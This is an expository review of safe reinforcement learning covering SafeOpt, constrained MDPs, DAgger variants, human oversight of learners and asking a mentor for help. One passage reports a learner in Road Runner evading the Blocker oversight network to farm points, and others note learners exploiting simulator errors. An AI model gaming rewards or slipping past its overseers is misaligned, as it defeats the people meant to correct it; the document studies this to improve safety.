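Experiments by Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, suggest that low prediction error is a poor guide to choosing a model to practise in. They trained plasma controllers for EXL-50U in four learned models and tested them in a physics simulator, not on the machine. The model with the lowest prediction error, 0.381 on a normalised scale, produced a controller that lasted for 90.5% of the test on average. A model with an error of 0.708 produced one that lasted for 99.0%. Each controller failed in only one of the six test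 conditions, the first after 43% of the time and the second after 94%. They trained only one such controller per model, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Randomisation, caution and correction

Domain randomisation makes exploitation harder, because a trick that depends on one exact value of the plasma's resistance will fail when the value changes. It protects against errors the designers anticipated, but varying the resistance won't introduce a type of crash that the simulator leaves out. Not all randomness helps. When Shi and colleagues added noise to the controllers' actions during training, the controllers completed 5 of 24 tests, compared with 19 without the noise. That result covers one noise setting, but *WoVR+* also warns that too much random exploration makes a world model's errors worse.

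Another remedy is to make the learner avoid situations in which the model is unreliable. Li and colleagues trained five versions of the part of their model that makes the predictions, and used the disagreement between them, u, as a measure of uncertainty. They then replaced the reward r with

r − λu

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 or less, the robot scored well inside the model but collided with things or failed to walk when they tested it outside. With λ at 2 or more, it stood still or barely moved. A value of 1 worked, and the method also produced a policy that walked on the real robot. However, the penalty helps only if the five versions disagree where they are wrong. If the recordings show thousands of ordinary situations and no crash, all five can agree that crashes don't happen.

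Designers can also correct the model by running the new policy in reality, recording where the predictions fail and training again. This removes the errors that the policy has exploited, but only after the policy has acted on them. That is acceptable when the mistake is a dropped cup. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate a disruption, Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic interlock. Their controllers learned to avoid disruptions in simulation but are "not guaranteed" to avoid them in the machine.

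## Second view: explore only where safety is already established

A learner can also practise on the real system from the start, as long as it tries only actions the evidence so far shows to be safe. The novice helicopter pilot in Moldovan and Abbeel's example did this by staying low enough to land. Doctors do it when they start a new drug at a small dose and raise the dose in steps. The actions the learner can already count as safe form its *safe set*, which starts small and grows as results come in.

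The main advantage is that every measurement comes from the real machine or patient, so the learner can't exploit simulator errors. This matters most where nobody can build a good simulator. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of treating spinal cord injuries with implanted electrodes. Doctors must choose among many electrode settings, and a bad one can be painful. But similar settings tend to have similar effects, so doctors can start near a safe setting and work outwards. Under certain assumptions, researchers can prove that a learner that explores this way is very unlikely to try an unsafe action, even during training.

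### How SafeOpt widens the safe set

Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting x with the highest value of an unknown quantity f(x), such as the muscle response to stimulation. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of f. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h, and the algorithm must never test an unsafe one. It works as follows:

1. The designers supply at least one setting that they know to be safe.
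2. After each trial, the algorithm computes a range that very probably contains f(x), for every setting x. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The range is μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β sets the level of confidence. The algorithm combines this with earlier ranges, so the lower bound l(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises.
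3. The designers also supply a number L, the most that f can change per unit of distance between settings. If x is already in the safe set, the algorithm adds every setting x′ for which l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two.
4. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best, and those where a good result would allow it to add new settings.
5. It tests whichever of these has the widest range, and returns to step 2.

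Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2, and the lower bound at a tested setting is 1.0. At a distance d, the value is at least 1.0 − 2d, so every setting within 0.5 is safe. If the algorithm tests the setting at distance 0.5 and finds a lower bound of 0.8 there, it can go another 0.4, to 0.9. If the lower bound at 0.9 is only 0.2, it can go just 0.1 further, because the safe step shrinks as the lower bound approaches the threshold.

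The proof that SafeOpt is safe uses induction. Assume that all the ranges really do contain the true values. The initial settings are safe because the designers knew them to be. Now suppose that every setting in the safe set is safe, and that the algorithm adds x′ because of its distance from x. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

The first inequality follows from the definition of L, the second holds because l(x) is a correct lower bound, and the third is the rule for adding x′. So x′ is safe too, and the algorithm never tests anything outside the safe set.

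The designers choose δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ all the ranges are correct for the entire run, however long it is. The delivery robot in the crowd, by contrast, faced a new 1% risk on every trip. A smaller δ makes the ranges wider and the safe set slower to grow. The formula for β also requires the designers to limit in advance how complicated f can be.

This doesn't contradict Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem, because SafeOpt doesn't have to work in every computable world. The limit L rules out worlds in which Hell lies right next to a safe setting. The guarantee is also weaker, because SafeOpt only has to come close to the best setting it can reach safely.

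Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. It explored a large part of the settings it could safely reach, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose settings below the safety threshold. They also tested it on film ratings, where a film was "unsafe" if the user gave it a below-average rating. SafeOpt recommended such films, but very rarely. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied the method to tuning the controller of a four-rotor drone.

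### A way back

SafeOpt can switch from any setting to any other, but a vehicle has to travel between places and may be unable to return. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to such problems with an algorithm called SafeMDP, which they illustrate with a planetary rover. The rover may visit a new location only if:

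- the location is safe by SafeOpt's rule;
- the rover can reach it in one step from locations it may already visit;
- the rover can get back to those locations by a route that is also safe.

The last condition keeps the rover from rolling into a level-floored pit that it couldn't climb out of. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the rover explores everything it can safely reach without getting stuck. But they assume that the designers know where every action leads and are unsure only how safe each place is, so the proof would not cover a rover that might slip on loose sand and end up somewhere else.

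*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) drops this assumption. The learner has a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each action. It stays within a zone of states and actions from which every possible next state is also in the zone, so it always has another safe action available. It doesn't have to be able to go back. A car on a motorway, for instance, cannot reverse but can safely keep going.

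Exploring a larger zone gives the learner more data, which makes the model more precise and shows that a still larger zone is safe. Yang and colleagues' method alternates between enlarging the zone and improving the model until neither can improve further. They argue that the zone reached at this equilibrium is the largest that safe exploration can achieve. Finding the most precise model exactly is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm approximates it. The algorithm broke no constraints in tests on standard control problems, but the theory covers only environments without randomness.

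Computation is another obstacle, because the time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however many measurements there are. They compared the two approaches on a map of Martian terrain, counting slopes steeper than 29° as unsafe. The new algorithm needed 0.79 seconds of computing to explore and never entered an unsafe square, while the older one needed 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe square once.

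Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. But the map has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 cannot simply be the number of safe squares. They acknowledge that the new algorithm needs more trials, which may be a poor tradeoff where trials are dangerous and computing power is plentiful.

### Learning what can be undone

A learner that doesn't know where its actions lead could try to estimate which of them it can undo. One clue is the order of events. In recordings of a kitchen, a broken cup always appears after the intact cup, while an open door appears before a closed one about as often as after it. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, describe an earlier method that used this clue, and propose a simpler one. After taking action a in state s, their program checks whether it gets back to s within K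 steps. It records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it doesn't, and updates its estimate of reversibility, Φ:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + αy

Here α sets how quickly the estimate changes. The program then subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, so actions that seem irreversible receive less reward. Sorstkins and colleagues combined this with *rollback*, which returns the learner to its previous state if a step turns out much worse than expected.

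The combination of rollback and the reversibility estimate was tested in a grid world where the learner has to walk past a cliff. Across 100,000 runs, an ordinary learner fell an average of 2.2 times per run, and a learner with the combination fell 0.0037 times, a reduction of 99.8%. Rollback alone achieved the same reduction. A learner with only the reversibility estimate fell about 2.4 times per run, slightly more often than the ordinary one.

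Even the effect of rollback is less impressive than it looks. The program decides to roll back only after it has seen the reward for a step, when the learner has already gone over the edge. The reported scores match the numbers of steps and falls only if undone steps are left out of the score, which suggests that the program did not count the falls it undid. With rollback alone, it undid 2.4 steps per run, close to the ordinary learner's 2.2 falls. Rollback is therefore a small reset, which is useful where a step can really be undone, but a rover's fall from a cliff can't be.

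A different weakness of the estimate is that the learner discovers a step is irreversible by taking it, unless Φ starts low. The best starting value was between 0 and 0.1 in the cliff world, but 0.8 to 0.9 in a simulated taxi task, where most moves were easy to reverse. So the designers had to know how dangerous the world was before they could choose the right value.

### Limits on average cost

Much research on safe reinforcement learning sets a weaker requirement than SafeOpt does. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the learner looks for the policy that maximises

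E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The factor γ makes later rewards and costs count for less, and d is the limit on the expected total cost. If γ is 1, and c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.001 per trip allows an average of one collision in 1,000 trips. A fleet that makes a million trips a year can therefore have 1,000 collisions a year and still comply.

The learner may also exceed the limit during training. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain the usual method, which is to train on the reward r − λc and keep adjusting the penalty λ:

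λ ← λ + α × (expected cost of the current policy − d)

Suppose the penalty λ starts at 0 and the first policy has an expected cost of 5, against a limit of 1. With a step size α of 0.1, the first update raises λ to 0.4, which may still be too low to change the learner's behaviour. If the learner trains on the real system, it keeps causing damage until the penalty is high enough. Murali and colleagues point out that most guarantees for such methods hold only on average or only after training ends.

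A *hard constraint* must hold at every step. Examples include the maximum torque on a robot's joints, which can cause permanent damage if exceeded even once, and the minimum distance between a car and other road users. Engineers often enforce such constraints with a safety filter, which checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if necessary. According to Yang and colleagues, filters based on hand-written rules are usually too restrictive and make the learner overly cautious. A limit on an average is adequate for wear or energy use, which build up gradually, but it can permit deaths if they are rare enough.

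### Cooling two real sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that used both kinds of limit while controlling the cooling plants of a university campus and of a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the target temperature of the chilled water.

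The program had to obey 59 constraints on its actions without exception. Another 24 constraints applied to later measurements, which it could only predict. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee these, and some small violations were acceptable. At each decision, the program first generated 100,000 possible actions that satisfied the 59 constraints. Several neural networks then predicted the energy use and later measurements for each action. The program discarded any action whose predicted measurements, plus a margin for differences between the networks' predictions, broke one of the 24 constraints. From the rest it usually chose an action with low predicted energy use, but sometimes it favoured actions for which the networks' predictions differed more, to learn more about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that if no action was safe,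 the program returned control to the plant's standard controller.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, but they had months of records from the standard controller, which followed fixed rules and had often used the same settings throughout. Because the actions in these records hardly varied, networks trained on them tended to make predictions that took little account of the program's actions. Data collected while the program was running were much more useful, but amounted to only about 300 measurements a day.

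The program and the standard controller alternated daily for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found that the program used 13% less energy at the commercial building and 9% less at the university. It satisfied the 24 constraints most of the time, about as often as the standard controller did. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, and the tests took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so the savings over a full year could be lower.

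These results show that a learner can explore a real plant and save energy within limits that people set. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the plant could tolerate occasional violations of the constraints that the program had to predict. The managers also found it hard to list every constraint in advance, although they could easily recognise a violation when they saw one. Some combinations of constraints left the program with no permissible action.

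### If L is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on L, which nobody knows exactly. In the example above, L was 2 and the algorithm counted everything within 0.5 of the tested setting as safe. If f can really change by 3 per unit of distance, it could fall to 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 at the edge of that region, and the next test could be a disaster. If the designers cautiously choose L = 10, the algorithm can move only 0.1 from the tested setting. Estimating L from trials is risky too, because the learner can measure only within the safe set, and f may be flat there but drop sharply just outside it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* objects that this use of smoothness adds a "critical hyperparameter", a value that the designers must choose well.

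Sui and colleagues offer a version without L, which counts a setting as safe if the Gaussian process gives a lower bound above the threshold. But its lower bounds for untested settings still depend on assumptions about how smoothly f varies. Designers cannot avoid such assumptions. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner cannot enlarge its zone unless data from inside the zone is informative about settings outside it, which requires some form of continuity. Where safety changes abruptly, as when a relay cuts the power at a fixed current, no finite L is correct, and the designers have to know where the jump is.

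### What lies beyond an unsafe gap

If the settings between 1.05 and 1.5 are unsafe and the best setting is 2, SafeOpt will never find it. Even a stretch that is safe by a small margin can stop the algorithm. If settings are 0.1 apart and L is 2, SafeOpt needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 at one setting to add the next, so it cannot cross a stretch where the true value is 0.1.

Sui and colleagues accept this loss, because no algorithm could use the same measurements and assumptions to establish that such settings are safe. If a doctor already knows from outside information that the setting at 2 is safe, the designers can include it as a second starting point, and SafeOpt will explore around both. This would help a rover only if it also had a safe route between the two places, and SafeMDP requires such a route between all its starting locations.

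### Where the safe start comes from

None of these methods can find its own first safe action. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without a safe starting location, and Yang and colleagues consider it almost impossible without a prior model. In practice, a safe but inefficient way of doing the job often already exists, such as the cooling plants' standard controllers.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a complete policy of this kind, which designers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic prediction of the further cost if the learner takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Between real runs, the learner practises in a world model, where each attempt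 ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. The learner then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from that point, so it does better by finding a safe route that earns more. The initial simulator therefore only needs to produce a safe policy, which the learner can improve on in reality.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned on average about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. But the guarantee covers only the expected cost of a run, and the car returned to a starting position after each run. They leave guarantees for particular dangerous states and learning without resets to future work.

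## Third view: learn from demonstrations and corrections

SOOPER needs a cautious policy before its first real run, and in many dangerous fields competent people already follow one. Drivers, surgeons and grid operators routinely avoid fatal actions, and a learner that copies them doesn't have to find out for itself which actions are fatal. Its designers don't need a simulator or a limit on how abruptly safety can change. They also don't have to assign a numerical penalty to a death, because the learner works from examples of good behaviour instead of a reward. If examples are not enough, the teacher can watch the learner practise and step in, as a driving instructor does.

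Researchers have long used this approach for machines that break when they fail. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists 1988 research on self-driving cars and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on helicopter flight among the classic applications. A skilled pilot can demonstrate how to fly a helicopter that a beginner experimenting freely would soon crash. Abbeel later used the example of a crashing helicopter to argue that ergodicity rarely holds.

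### Copying recorded actions

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. A teacher performs the task while a computer records each state s and the action a that the teacher chose. Designers then train a policy π to make the following quantity small, summed over all recorded steps:

−Σ log π(a | s)

This is the formula for training a world model, except that the network predicts the teacher's next action instead of the next state. The learner takes no actions until training ends.

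The recordings cover only the states the teacher reached. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain little about steering back from the edge. If the learner drifts towards the edge, where it has few examples to follow, it makes more mistakes and drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a limit on the damage, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that a run has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the teacher on an average share ε of the steps in the teacher's own runs. Then

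expected cost of learner ≤ expected cost of teacher + T²ε

If the learner's error rate on the teacher's course is ε per step, its chance of making any mistake there in a run of T steps is at most Tε. One mistake can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε. For an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, this limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is every step in the run. A policy that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time can fail completely if it always makes its one mistake at the first step and that mistake leads into a trap.

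If the learner instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step and can't recover from any mistake, it has a 63% chance of leaving the teacher's course within 100 steps. On average, it spends about 37 of those steps off course. The upper bound on this average grows with the square of the run's length, as does the bound in the simulation lemma.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the teacher also gives advice about the states that the learner gets itself into:

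1. The teacher performs the task, and the designers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learner runs its current policy. In some versions a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the learner's or the teacher's action takes effect, and the teacher's share shrinks from round to round.
3. For every state in the run, the teacher supplies the action that they would have taken.
4. The designers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
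5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on separate test data.

After a few rounds the data include the edge of the lane and the teacher's way back from it. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

uTε

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy over all the states that the learner visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The formula comes from comparing runs in which the learner controls the first part and the teacher the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the learner errs at that step, and then it adds at most u. Over T steps, this adds at most uTε.

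Suppose the teacher can always repair a mistake with an added loss of 2. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning.

### When the teacher cannot repair the mistake

If the mistake sends the car over a cliff near the start of the run, a teacher who takes over afterwards can't help. All the remaining steps are lost, so u is as large as T, and uTε becomes T²ε. DAgger's advantage in these formulas comes entirely from the possibility of recovery, so it disappears when a mistake is irreversible.

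Ross and colleagues' guarantee also requires more practice as mistakes become harder to repair. With a fixed number of runs per round, the number of rounds grows with u²T². Raising u from 2 to 100 therefore requires 2,500 times as many rounds in which the learner acts for itself.

These are limits, and actual results may be much better. A single fatal action available in a state the learner reaches is enough to make u large, even if the learner hardly ever takes it.

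Foster and colleagues found that the comparison had also been too hard on behaviour cloning. They analysed the version that minimises −Σ log π(a | s). Let n be the number of demonstrated runs, R the largest possible total reward in a run, and |Π| the number of policies that the training method can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by no more than

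8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The limit doesn't depend directly on the run's length T, although R may grow with T. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the limit grows in proportion to T, which matches DAgger's best possible guarantee. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, no interactive method can improve on this limit for every set of policies.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. More demonstrations reduce the chance that a run contains any departure from the teacher's actions, and the loss from a departure is at most R, even if it can't be repaired. With a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, the chance of a departure is at most about 140/n per run. If the teacher never crashes, the learner can crash only in a run that contains a departure. About 14,000 demonstrations therefore keep the risk of a crash to 1% per run, and 1.4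 million keep it to one in 10,000. So a cloned policy can be safe even if mistakes are irreversible, but this requires many demonstrations.

This result depends on three conditions. One of the candidate policies must match the teacher exactly, the number of candidates must not grow with the length of the run, and the teacher must always do the same thing in the same state. Human teachers often break the first condition, since a driver may react to a siren that the learner's cameras don't record. They break the third whenever they act differently in the same state on different days. Recoverability matters again with these more realistic teachers. Foster and colleagues show that when the teacher varies and a single action can change the total reward by a lot, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² for any method.

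Their experiments fit the theory. Cloned policies for a simulated walking figure and a video game did not fall further behind their teachers as the runs got longer. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complicated policy. The learners had the same network design as their teachers, so they could always represent the teacher's policy. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice. In one of their constructed examples, the teacher's first action is very hard to copy, and DAgger succeeds only because the error can be corrected at the second step, which it learns to do.

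### Letting a person take over

Another problem with using plain DAgger for dangerous tasks is that in step 2 the learner may drive towards a wall while the teacher only records what they would have done. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this can compromise safety during training. It can also make the teaching worse, because people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and their judgement suffers when their actions have no effect or take effect only some of the time.

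In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the learner and takes over when the situation looks unsafe to them. The person keeps uninterrupted control until they have steered back to safety, then returns control to the learner. The program records only these recoveries, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars while a safety driver sat ready. All the policies started from the same 10,000 recorded actions, and each method then refined its policy over five more rounds. On five test layouts, the policy trained only by cloning left the simulated road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger's stayed on the road without colliding. Kelly and colleagues consider the test too small to justify more than further trials.

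The program also used the takeovers to estimate which situations were risky. The learner consisted of several networks, and the program recorded how much their outputs differed whenever the person took over. It then set a risk threshold at the average difference over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started in situations below it.

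### Trial without error

In HG-DAgger the learner only imitates. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether a person could also prevent every catastrophe while a reinforcement learner practised from scratch. They used three Atari video games and declared certain events catastrophic:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen;
- in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers;
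- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

For about four hours, one of the researchers acted as overseer, watching every frame of a slowed-down game. The overseer could replace any catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect, and the learner received a penalty for each action replaced. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

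This arrangement avoids the problem of recordings that contain no crashes. The learner kept attempting catastrophic actions and the overseer stopped them, so the Blocker had examples of these actions even though they were never carried out.

Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners with the overseer and then the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 5,000 per million frames to 100.

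The Blocker failed in Road Runner because the learner had an incentive to get past it. Dying at the right moment let the learner repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to wait to be caught in the top right corner of the screen, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous.

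Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties alone after the first phase, with nobody blocking the learner. These learners never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the learner kept forgetting to avoid them. Long after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and 0.3 as its parameters changed. An overseer therefore can't leave just because a learner of this kind has behaved well for a while.

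The cost in human time is

time to judge one frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × examples needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Once the learner became careful, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if it had been that careful from the start, the overseer would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a learner might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it can fall from, they estimate at least a year. This kind of oversight takes longer with a safer learner because dangerous moments are rarer. One remedy they propose is a learner that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is still there to stop it.

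### Robots that learn from takeovers

Later work on robots needed far less human time. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines demonstrations, takeovers and reinforcement learning. (This is a different Luo from the one who worked on cooling plants.) Training usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises on its own, and a person can take control at any time with a hand-held device. Half of each batch of training data comes from the demonstrations and half from practice, and the robot is rewarded only for completing the task.

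The robots learned to assemble a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt and flip an object in a pan, among other tasks. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours, and the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. On average, their success rate was about twice that of policies that only imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. For comparison, an early system, QT-Opt, used more than 580,000 real grasps to learn to pick things up, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

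HIL-SERL relied on both a human operator and a separate low-level controller for safety. The controller kept the arm safe enough to try random actions, so a lapse in the operator's attention would usually have led to nothing worse than a failed attempt.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar combination to a much larger model at Physical Intelligence. The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, the robot then made attempts, and people marked each one as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator took over to correct mistakes. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The program used these predictions to label each action as helpful or unhelpful, but it labelled every human correction as helpful. The policy trained on all the actions with their labels, and in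 use it was instructed to produce helpful ones.

The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, in one case for 13 hours without a break. On espresso and varied laundry, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human takeovers.

Amin and colleagues don't think corrections alone would have been enough. Operators disrupt the task when they take over, correct some mistakes better than others, and can't easily teach a robot to be faster. The team used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and let the robot learn the fine details through its own practice. In a test with one T-shirt and no corrections, the robot learned to fold the shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

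These results are strong evidence that demonstrations and takeovers speed up real-world practice, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the failures included spilled coffee and badly folded shirts. Success rates of just over 90% are useful in a café but would be far too low for surgery. People also had to reset the scene after each attempt, which would be impossible after an irreversible failure.

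Research in 2026 has concentrated on the operator's workload. *ReF-HIL* (2026) measures performance by the amount of human intervention as well as the robot's success and speed. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that most earlier systems leave the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and work out the correction. It gives these jobs to a second learned program and keeps the person as a backup.

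### Late reactions, lapses and the teacher's limits

A person can correct only the mistakes they notice in time. Kelly and colleagues state that their method does not suit tasks in which the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger. The overseer in Saunders and colleagues' study took 0.8 seconds on average to judge a frame, and a car at 108 km/h travels 24 metres in that time. Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. This ruled out losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor can compensate by taking over sooner, but the learner then gets less practice near the danger. Slowing the task down also helps, but that isn't possible in motorway traffic.

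An overseer's attention is harder to guarantee as the learner improves and interventions become rarer. With one attempted catastrophe per 100,000 frames, an overseer working at Saunders and colleagues' pace would watch for 22 hours between interventions. A few mistakes can matter a great deal. After the early Blocker failed in Road Runner, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths. Some of the wrong labels may have come from lapses of attention and others from difficult cases. Checking recordings afterwards improves the next policy but can't prevent harm that has already happened. A supervisor may also be absent, like the two experts who left the Newcastle operation before it ended. Learned supervisors such as the one in *UniIntervene++* don't get tired, but a learner may still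 find a way past them, as it did with the Blocker in Road Runner.

The teacher's ability sets another limit. According to Amin and colleagues, a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. This matters little where people already do the job safely. Supervisors also need less skill than demonstrators. Saunders and colleagues' overseers only had to recognise and avert an imminent catastrophe, without needing to be good at the game. RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++*, depends even less on the supervisor's skill. It treats the start of a takeover as a penalty, so the learner can benefit even if the correction is clumsy.

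Designers who want a policy to do more than the teacher can show usually add reinforcement learning, as in both robot systems. But Saunders and colleagues warn that this can introduce catastrophic behaviour into a policy that was safe when it only imitated. Demonstrations also cover only situations that the teachers have met. In any other situation, a cloned policy still produces an action, and nobody can tell that it is a guess unless the designers have added a measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement between networks in HG-DAgger.

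## Fourth view: ask for help or decline to act in unfamiliar situations

A learner could act alone only where it has experience, and otherwise ask a competent person or decline to act, instead of guessing as a cloned policy does. Junior doctors work this way when they treat routine cases themselves and call a senior colleague about the rest.

By asking for help, the learner learns what to do in a dangerous situation without first trying the wrong action, and it needs no simulator or safe starting region. The person who helps, its *mentor*, can do other work between questions, unlike the overseer who watched every frame of the Atari games. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such a learner can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if it starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and is never reset.

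### When the learner asks

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner observes a state at each step, decides whether to ask a mentor for help, and then acts. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take. Over T steps, both the learner's regret and its number of questions must grow more slowly than T, so that the average of each per step goes to zero. Regret compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state, so falling into a trap counts against the learner.

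The learner decides as follows:

1. A prediction program, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action for the current state.
2. The learner looks for the most similar stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that state is further away than a threshold ε, the learner asks, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks about some familiar states at random, to keep training the prediction program.

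The check depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose the program proposes accelerating in a state close to one where the mentor braked. If the mentor has never accelerated in a similar state, the learner asks for help.

This works only if knowledge transfers between similar states, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two states s and s′ at a distance d(s, s′),

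|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × d(s, s′)

The left-hand side is the change in safety if the learner in state s uses the mentor's answer for s′. If L is 1 and the states are 0.001 apart, using that answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. SafeOpt made a similar assumption and required the value of L. This learner doesn't require it, although its guarantee gets weaker as L grows.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

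As with the delivery robot, the learner's chance of getting through a whole run is the product of its chances of avoiding a catastrophe at each step. Adding these chances, as one adds rewards, would hide the danger. With a 1% risk at each of 10,000 steps, the sum is 9,900 out of a possible 10,000, but the product is practically zero. A learner can run this risk and still meet the usual guarantee that average regret goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. For example, a risk of 1/√T per step goes to zero as T grows, but equals 1% when T is 10,000.

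Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* added risk to go to zero as T grows. A longer run gives the learner more chances to fail, but the total risk can still fall because the designers choose ε to suit the planned length. For a longer run they set a stricter threshold, which makes each mistake less dangerous.

The learner uses only the mentor's answers as feedback, never rewards. In reality it could observe whether a catastrophe had happened, but not how likely one had been.

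### A safe mentor is not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, in the worst case a learner either asks for help constantly or becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

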